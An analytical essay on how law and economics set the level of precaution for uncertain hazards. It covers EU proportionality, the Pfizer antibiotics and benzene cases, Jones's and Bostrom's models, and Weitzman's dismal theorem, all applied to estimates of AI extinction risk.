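A measure is necessary if no less burdensome measure would work as well. If a short questionnaire caught as many infected passengers as a two-hour medical examination, the examination would be unnecessary. The probability of a pandemic doesn't affect this comparison, because both measures would guard against the same pandemic.

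Balance means comparing the burden on the people affected with the good the measure does. A higher probability of harm does count here, since it makes the same measure more beneficial. But judges rarely calculate anything, and the European Court of Justice often merges balance with necessity, depending on how much discretion it thinks a government should have.

People burdened by a rule use the proportionality test to argue that the rule is too strict, so the test mainly sets a maximum strictness. The charge of inconsistency depends on a minimum strictness that the hazard requires. An AI company could invoke proportionality against a ban it thought excessive, but the test would be much less help to a citizen who thought disclosure laws were too weak for a 10% risk of extinction.

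### A chosen level of protection

The European Union's general guidance on uncertain hazards is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to guard against serious harm. The Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to explain when officials could rely on the principle and to stop governments from using it as a pretext for protecting their own industries from foreign competition.

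Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. The principle applies if the science still leaves the risk uncertain. Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision about how much risk society will accept. Officials can choose anything from a research programme to a ban, and sometimes they should do nothing. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible. An official who followed this advice couldn't dismiss Evan Hubinger's estimate merely because most specialists give lower ones.

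If officials act, the European Commission wants their measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures in similar areas, and open to review as the science develops. Officials must also compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. The comparison covers more than economics, and protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. Where harm would appear only ten or twenty years after exposure, officials may have to act at once, because nobody can remove the risk later.

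The Commission defines proportionality as fitting measures to "the chosen level of protection", which differs from all four quantities in the dam example. Society decides how much risk may remain, and a proportionate rule reduces the risk to that level without restricting people more than necessary. If the present probability is *p* and the acceptable one is *t*, the rule must remove a share of the risk equal to 1 − *t*/*p*. Suppose the acceptable probability for both invented hazards is 0.01%. The laboratory rule must then remove 90% of the risk, and the sealed rooms remove just enough. A rule for the flu must remove 99.9%, and airport screening removes far less. A hazard already at 0.01% or below needs no rule.

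On this definition, a higher probability calls for a more effective rule, and the last few percentage points of risk reduction can be very expensive. Closing the borders might be proportionate if it were the only way to remove 99.9% of the flu risk. The Commission accepts that a total ban is excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others. But it rules out aiming for zero risk, and officials still have to weigh the costs.

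This is the best legal support so far for the critics' assumption, but it requires both Hubinger's estimate of the probability, which he has given, and the probability he considers acceptable. Someone who accepted a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI could consistently support having no rules at all. Few people would admit to that view, so asking what probability someone considers acceptable could reveal more than asking for their estimate.

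European law also imposes some of its strictest rules without estimating each product's probability of harm. A company can't sell a medicine, a pesticide or a food additive until the authorities have approved it, so a new sweetener needs approval even if every toxicologist expects it to be harmless. Legislators decided that these types of product were dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on their makers. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to prove the danger. Officials can shift that burden to a manufacturer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

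### The antibiotics case

A lawsuit by Pfizer soon gave European judges a chance to say how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. In December 1998 the Council of EU ministers banned four antibiotics used in animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban in case T-13/99.

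*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes the evidence on virginiamycin. A Danish laboratory had warned that it could make bacteria resistant to a whole class of drugs, but conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using that class on people. The EU's scientific committee concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures for how much resistance passed from livestock to humans. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence of such transfer. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new, but the Council still imposed the ban.

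In September 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on antibiotic additives. According to the press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture", and that there must be some probability that the harm will occur. But authorities do not have to wait for proof that the danger is real or serious, and they may depart from their scientific advisers. Segnana explains that they must then give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the advice they reject.

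The judges upheld a complete ban without asking for a numerical estimate of how likely the harm was. They did so because the Council had some scientific evidence and because resistance is almost irreversible once it spreads. They let the Council decide how much risk was acceptable and would have intervened only if it had made a manifest error. The probability of harm had to be more than hypothetical, but above that threshold, a higher probability would not have obliged the Council to do more.

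A bare p(doom) would probably fail this test, whatever its size. The judges wanted advice from experts who were excellent, independent and open about their methods. An insider's estimate posted on X meets at most the first condition. A court like this would take seriously Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has adequately justified such estimates. Evidence of how AI systems behave in tests would help a government more than a higher p(doom).

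### One in a billion and one in a thousand

American judges have used numerical probabilities to explain which risks are worth regulating. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, cut the limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had no good evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could manage. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

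Justice Stevens wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion, no part of which had the support of more than four of the nine justices. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that before OSHA issues a standard, it must find that workers face a significant risk and that a change in practices can remove or lessen it. He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

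These examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the range between them to OSHA, adding that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". The benzene risk may have been near the upper end. Industry witnesses had testified that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposure would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. The Court took no view on whether that was significant. OSHA lost because it had relied on a general policy instead of making a finding about the risk. It later made that finding and used it to justify adopting the same limit, 1 part per million, in 1987. J. J. Keller's *OSHA reopens benzene comment period* (2026) reports that the agency is now consulting on changes to the benzene standard.

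Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". The agency has to show only that the chance of death is probably large enough to matter, not that any worker will probably die, and it can rely on the best available evidence instead of scientific certainty. If Congress applied the same standard to AI, a regulator could act without believing that catastrophe was likely. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is nearly four times the one-in-a-thousand example, so Stevens's examples can't separate a sceptic at 0.38% from Amodei at 25%. The regulator's difficulty would be finding solid evidence for either figure.

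OSHA may regulate a significant risk, but the existence of that risk does not determine how strict the rule should be. The lead opinion left open whether benefits must be in reasonable proportion to costs. Justice Powell thought they must, and would have rejected any standard whose cost was "wholly disproportionate" to its expected benefits. OSHA still considers what a rule achieves. Haynes Boone's *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules* describes a recent OSHA proposal to abolish a lighting standard because it "does not reduce a significant risk to workers". OSHA reasoned that employers can see bad lighting and would fix it anyway, so the rule adds little even if working in the dark is dangerous.

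### Cost-effective measures and grave harms

According to the European Commission, the precautionary principle first gained international recognition in 1982, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Under that charter, activities should not proceed until people fully understand the harm they might do. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is more modest. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Economists call a measure cost-effective if it reaches a given goal more cheaply than the alternatives, but this definition doesn't settle how ambitious the goal should be. In ordinary speech the phrase often means that something is worth the money, which depends on weighing its benefits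 against its costs. The declaration does not specify which meaning applies. Both depend on how much protection a measure provides for its cost. If airport screening and sealed laboratory rooms cost the same, screening is slightly more cost-effective, because it removes 0.10 points of risk instead of 0.09.

The Rio wording also rules out only one excuse for doing nothing, the lack of certainty. A government that adopts a cheap measure and leaves most of the danger in place has arguably kept to the principle.

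International judges have since come closer to setting a floor. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in May 2024, and the International Court of Justice, in July 2025, gave advisory opinions on what countries must do about climate change. Such opinions carry authority but, unlike judgments, don't bind countries. The 2025 opinion was unanimous, according to the American Society of International Law. Both opinions rely on due diligence, a duty to take proper care. According to the legal forum Verfassungsblog, this is mostly an obligation to behave in a certain way, not to achieve a particular result. Under the 2025 opinion, according to a University of Auckland analysis, countries must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm as far as possible.

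The International Court of Justice held that the standard of care for climate change is stringent because the harm is so grave. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) explains that a country must take substantive measures and also follow procedures such as assessing risks beforehand. The court did not base this strictness on a change in probability, since scientists already agreed that emissions were doing damage. But the seabed chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal had held in 2011 that riskier activities call for stricter care, which would include activities more likely to cause a disaster. Neither court gave a formula for how much stricter the care should be.

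A duty of effort requires only reasonable measures, which matters for the charge of inconsistency. If airport screening were the only reasonable measure against the flu, a country that carried it out properly would have met its duty, even with 9.9% of the risk remaining. If the country also had a vaccine and could afford to distribute it, it would have to do that too. The duty also grows with a country's capabilities, so it would be heavier for rich countries with large AI industries if judges ever extended it to AI.

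In the 2025 opinion, the judges held that countries still have a duty to prevent climate harm even though many people cause it in many ways. A supporter of strict AI rules might cite this in reply to Bessent's argument about China, but acting alone reduces risk much more certainly in the climate case. If one country emits a tonne less carbon dioxide, there is usually less in the air, whatever other countries do. A pause in AI development at home may prevent nothing if a rival company builds the same dangerous system a few months later.

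### Does strictness have to rise in step?

None of these tests would require a government to double the strictness of a rule because its estimate of the probability of a disaster had risen from 5% to 10%. French law comes fairly close in its wording. Under the Charter for the Environment, when damage is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, public authorities must assess the risk and adopt temporary measures commensurate with it. This creates a duty to act, but "commensurate" leaves open whether the measures must fit the probability of the damage, its gravity or both.

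An Australian judge, Brian Preston, was more explicit in *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), a dispute about a mobile phone mast. He held that the more significant and the more uncertain a threat is, the greater the precaution it requires. Strictness then rises with uncertainty, which is different from probability. On that view, the previous section's chemical, which toxicologists disagree about, would need more precaution than the rocket part, though both carry a 5% risk. The rocket part's risk is known, so ordinary rules of prevention apply to it. Preston also thought that the precautionary principle should not be used to try to avoid all risks.

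The European Commission's requirement of consistency gives critics a more useful argument. The Commission holds that measures based on incomplete evidence should be similar in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where the evidence is complete. On this view, ignorance about AI is a poor reason to treat it more leniently than aircraft or reactors, and comparing an AI company with Boeing is a respectable legal argument. A government could answer that the two areas are not equivalent, for example because an aviation regulator can keep an unsafe aircraft out of its country's airspace, while a dangerous model trained abroad could still do harm at home.

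## How much precaution a given probability justifies

Economists put a figure on how much precaution a risk deserves, which judges rarely do. They convert the expected loss into money and compare it with the cost of reducing it. Their method directly supports step 2 of the charge of inconsistency, which ties the strictness of rules to the size of the hazard. At the probabilities Hubinger and Amodei have stated, it justifies spending very large sums on making AI safer. The case for restricting AI is less clear, because restrictions would also delay any benefits from AI.

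### The price of a small risk

Regulators estimate the value of a statistical life, the sum they use for preventing one expected death, from what people charge or pay for small changes in their own risk. Suppose 10,000 workers will each do a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more a year. On average one of them will die, and together they earn an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this type, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

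In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or 6% of income. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of gross domestic product in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

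For a 10% risk, the same multiplication gives $1 million a person, nearly twelve years' income and more than most people could pay. The workers' wages show how much extra pay people want for taking a one-in-10,000 risk. That amount can't be scaled up indefinitely, because people who give up more and more of their income start to give up things they need. A budget for a large risk has to allow for this.

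### Jones's spending rule

Jones imagines a typical person who spends an amount *x* on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest of their income, *c*. After about a decade, AI kills everyone with probability δ, which falls as *x* rises. If that doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value of *V* as seen from today. The person should keep moving money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in both uses:

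u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives the spending rule:

x / c = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk shrinks when everyone spends 1% more on safety. The value of life is *V* measured in years of consumption. Jones takes the risk to be 1% and effectiveness to be at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut the risk to at most 0.9999%. Since Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, or more than $500 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

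With a 10% risk the answer is 0.01 × 10% × 180 = 18% of consumption, or about 15% of income. This simplest form of the expected-cost argument seems to count strongly against anyone who states 10% and supports only cheap precautions, but it keeps the effectiveness of spending at 0.01. Someone who believes in a 10% risk and thinks that spending works a tenth as well as Jones assumes is back at 1.8% of consumption. Nobody has measured how well spending on AI safety works, and Jones offers 0.01 only as a plausible figure.

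### From a rule of thumb to a budget

Jones's full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns to spending. His baseline assumes that half of a 1% risk cannot be removed however much is spent, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and that the danger arrives in ten years. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

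| Assumption changed | Best budget, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

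Putting a 10% risk into the same equation gives a budget of about 40% of GDP, which would lower the risk to 5.3%. Someone who estimates a 10% risk is therefore committed to about two and a half times the spending of someone who estimates 1%, if they agree about everything else. The budget rises more slowly than the probability because each further dollar is a greater sacrifice and reduces the risk by less.

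In some cases the best budget is zero. On Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about $3 worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it. The same is true if the risk is 0.1%, because the dollar then buys 30 cents' worth. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade, so on these assumptions they could consistently favour spending nothing. If the risk is 10%, the first dollar buys $30 worth, and spending nothing would be best only if spending were at least thirty times less effective than in the baseline.

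Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the risk, the effectiveness and the value of life at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations it was zero. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to 13%. A government that doesn't know which simulation resembles the real world has to choose one budget, and the best single budget isn't the average of the best budgets for each simulation. Still, these figures give no weight to future generations. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, easy to justify.

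### What governments should pay

Governments choose individual safety programmes rather than an overall share of GDP to spend on safety, and Shulman and Thornley test a list of such programmes by the ordinary standards of American cost-benefit analysis. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

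Shulman and Thornley's list of precautions includes prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If the precautions lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life. Economists discount benefits that arrive later, but even if all the benefits came after ten years and were discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in federal guidance, they would be worth $646 billion. On figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

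The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points. The argument for it is that, across a huge number of worlds like this one, the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand. This is a guess, but there is some room for error. On the most cautious figures, the programmes would still pay for themselves if they worked in one world out of 1,600.

AI is the largest of their three risks, yet it gets at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, while pandemics get more than 90%. People know how to make vaccines and test waste water, but don't yet know how to spend $300 billion usefully on aligning AI. That is a more likely explanation for the split than inconsistency, though a critic could allege inconsistency here too.

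Shulman and Thornley also use cost-benefit analysis to set an upper limit on precaution. Some philosophers think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, which would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments that acted on this belief might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove them. Under cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. The analysis also sets a minimum, which critics couldn't find in the courts' tests, because it implies that a government should fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

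### American guidance on catastrophes

Federal agencies make calculations like these for ordinary rules under the White House's Circular A-4. Phillips-Robins (2022) reported in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that they had still published no assessment of the value of regulating hostile AI or preventing a pandemic. He proposed adding catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. He preferred cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle, partly because agencies were already used to it. But he thought numbers alone were a poor basis for a rule whose benefits depended on a very small chance of an enormous loss, and wanted agencies to justify such rules in words as well.

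When the Biden administration drafted a new version of Circular A-4 in 2023, LawAI, a legal research organisation, asked it to cover catastrophic and existential risks and to stop discounting irreversible harms. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, explains that the final version, released on 9 November 2023, used a discount rate of 2% and broadened the analysis to effects outside the United States. Both changes raise the estimated benefit of preventing global disasters. Preventing a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now is worth about $370 billion today at 2%, but only $34 billion at 7%. Since Americans are about 4% of the world's population, counting everyone's lives equally, rather than only Americans' lives, would multiply the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe by more than twenty.

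The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 6 February 2025 the Federal Register (2025) published an executive order by President Trump that required the budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version (text in GovInfo, 2025). In April the director, Russell Vought (2025), also reinstated the 1992 version of a companion document on federal programmes, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

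Shulman and Thornley's list would pass under the old circular too, because they already used the 7% rate. The order's "ten-for-one rule" is a bigger obstacle to regulation. An agency that proposes a new rule must name ten existing ones to eliminate, whether the new rule would prevent a few accidents or a global catastrophe.

### Spending money and restricting AI

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A country could follow the resulting spending rule, devote 16% of GDP to safety research, and have no AI laws. The cost of such research is whatever else the money would have bought. A pause or a licensing system might cost the government very little, but people would get the benefits of AI later or not at all.

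Both costs can be expressed in money. The 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid was mostly business lost as people stayed at home and shops closed, so it was effectively the cost of restrictions. On Jones's figures, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth up to $100,000 to each American, or about $33 trillion for 330 million people, which is more than a year of US GDP. If AI offered only a few points of economic growth, a pause that worked would be worth much more than the growth it gave up.

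The two instruments can also be combined. Jones asks whether governments should tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. He argues that AI laboratories will take too much risk because they don't bear the risks they create for everyone else. A tax would slow the laboratories a little and pay for some of the research. His rule doesn't show how high to set the tax, because that depends on how much good AI would do.

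### Extinction risk for the sake of growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking to become much richer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% in every year of use, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six times annual consumption to the average American, so a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the risk is then as bad as the growth is good.

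In Jones's model, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra money declines. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. On this assumption, people should run the AI for forty years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the danger costs 12% of consumption from the start, and they should never switch the AI on. More risk-averse people, whose satisfaction levels off as they get richer, should stop after two to five years, with a total risk of 2–4%.

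In a second version of the model, everyone takes the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth alone and for 10% growth plus medical advances that halve the death rate.

| Aversion to risk | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low (each doubling of income adds about the same) | 35% | 57% |
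| Higher | 4.9% | 29% |
| Higher still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For the most cautious people, even infinite wealth would only justify a 2.6% risk of being killed by AI. Jones's explanation is that extra goods add little to the lives of people who already have plenty. Rich people lack time to enjoy what they have, and halving the death rate would raise their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Dying of cancer is as great a loss as being killed by AI, so it can make sense to accept more risk from AI in exchange for less risk from cancer.

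By these results, Hubinger's 10% risk is far too high for cautious people if AI only makes them richer, but well within their limit if AI also doubles their lifespan. Whether a 10% risk justifies stopping AI therefore depends heavily on a medical forecast, for which nobody has much evidence either. Someone who estimates the risk at 25% and opposes a ban can't justify that position by economic growth alone unless they care very little about risk.

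Jones lists some important omissions in his model. It covers only using AI now or never using it, although waiting for a safer version might be better than both. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people would think extinction much worse and would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

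### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument much further. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people who are already alive, and asks when superintelligence would lengthen their lives on average.

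He gives them another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

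(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%. (It is a coincidence that Jones's model also produced 33%.) Bostrom's limits are much higher than most of Jones's because this inequality counts a year in the distant future as much as next year, and counts the thousandth year of a life as much as the fortieth.

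An average gain in life expectancy doesn't mean that people should build superintelligence immediately. Bostrom's next model lets them wait while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of waiting costs a person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. The starting risk isn't in this formula. It affects only how long people have to wait. The formula gives these results:

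| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait, starting from 10% | Wait, starting from 25% | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 2.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

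Very slow research favours an early launch, because people would die waiting for little improvement. The wait is also short when research is very fast. At Hubinger's 10%, delay is worthwhile only if research removes more than about a fifth of the remaining risk every year. Bostrom gets somewhat longer waits when he assumes people care less about the distant future. For example, a 3% discount rate lowers the launch point in the 10% row from 19% to 15%.

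Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change. Researchers would probably learn most in the first months after they had a finished system to examine, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results. His model therefore offers some support for a strict rule, but one that would apply to the release of a finished system and do little to slow the research that leads to it.

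Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves out the interests of people who don't exist yet, and treats the launch date as something one decision-maker can set. Real pauses could come too early, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into permanent bans. He also acknowledges that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. If people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, he estimates that a fifty-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay would now.

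### What the life-expectancy sums leave out

Leaving out future generations changes the answer a lot. With a fifty-year wait for a much safer system, most of today's adults would lose their chance of a longer life, but people born in the next century would lose almost nothing and might exist only because of the delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction. Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution, though. In Jones's model, it lowers the highest risk that the most cautious people accept in exchange for unlimited wealth from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises that figure from 27% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. This result depends on Jones comparing AI now with no AI ever. If it were possible to wait, future people could have their longer lives without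 taking such a large risk.

An average can also hide big differences between people. If everyone would gain 20 years, an 80-year-old who expects to live another eight should accept a risk of up to 71%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would bring the launch forward. He also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got to live 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would rise at any risk below 77%, even though nine people out of ten would risk their lives and gain nothing.

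The moral difficulty is clearer in a footnote, where Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that superintelligence is expected to kill. On that reading, the inequality is equally favourable to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people, nearly eight billion, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would regard that as an atrocity. Yet for anyone who cares about the human future, it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the 240 million survivors could rebuild.

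Bostrom has replied that the inequality only establishes when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. This is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the model less useful for justifying a high risk. If people may reject the killings for reasons unrelated to life expectancy, they may reject the gamble on technology for such reasons too.

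In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's caveats too convenient, since they let Bostrom disown a conclusion that politicians may still act on. He also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He expects that ordinary people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster. He cites no survey, but Bostrom himself says few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. Bostrom allows for some of this caution in his later models, and it lengthens the recommended delays only moderately.

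Haggstrom's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have risky surgery, but a few companies would decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. Haggstrom concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers first get the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. By that standard, a laboratory that puts the risk at 1% would need consent just as much as one that puts it at 25%.

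## Precaution when probabilities are tiny or unknown

Jones and Bostrom both multiply a probability by the value of what people could lose. This method can lead to absurd recommendations when the probability is extremely small, and it can't be used when the probability is unknown. People who distrust it often turn to the precautionary principle, but critics say the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing.

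### When a tiny risk outweighs everything else

If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss is therefore worth $80 million. If humanity's future would otherwise hold 100 trillion lives, and we count those too, eliminating the same risk is worth $1 trillion. Nobody can be sure that any particular far-fetched disaster is less likely than one in a billion, so this reasoning could put any sufficiently frightening scenario ahead of hospitals and schools for funding. Bostrom calls a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In his thought experiment, an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the money.

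The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the expected loss may have no limit, depending on how quickly probabilities shrink as disasters grow. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and each disaster ten times as costly is a fifth as likely. The $1 trillion disaster adds $0.1 trillion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion disaster adds $0.2 trillion, the $100 trillion disaster adds $0.4 trillion, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, the amounts would halve each time and the total would never exceed $0.2 trillion.

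Weitzman's result, which he named the dismal theorem, concerns satisfaction instead of dollars. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In a common economic model, its worth grows like e^(ηy), where *y* is the fall in the logarithm of people's consumption and η measures their aversion to risk. If people knew how variable the future was, *y* could follow a bell curve, whose tail shrinks like e^(−cy²) for some constant *c*, fast enough to keep the expected worth finite. But people have to infer that variability from a limited record, which gives *y* a fat tail that shrinks only like 1/y^k for some constant *k*. Because e^(ηy) grows faster than any power of *y*, the expected worth of a dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to pass on one certain dollar.

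Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. When he limited how bad the worst outcome could be, he found that the answer depended heavily on the limit. In the dollar example, the expected loss is $1.5 trillion if the list stops after four disasters and $3.1 trillion if it stops after five.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and the measure of satisfaction falls steeply without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, and nobody behaves like that. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once economists realistically limit the value of an extra dollar, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more precaution than a fat-tailed one. He concluded that the shape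 of the tail doesn't by itself settle how much to spend.

Both replies are convincing objections to the infinite result, but they don't refute Weitzman's more modest point, since officials still have to choose a limit. Extinction at least suggests one. The philosopher John Broome has pointed out that people are a finite species on a finite planet, so there must be some limit to how bad anything that happens here can be.

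None of this refutes a 10% estimate. The absurd results come from combining probabilities too small to check with boundless or nearly boundless losses. Hubinger's 10% is far larger, and it implies an enormous expected loss without counting future people. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260. A critic who compares Hubinger to Pascal's mugger has to show that Hubinger's estimate is far too high. The comparison fits better when someone defends a minor rule by saying it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion, because the chance that the rule prevents extinction is then tiny.

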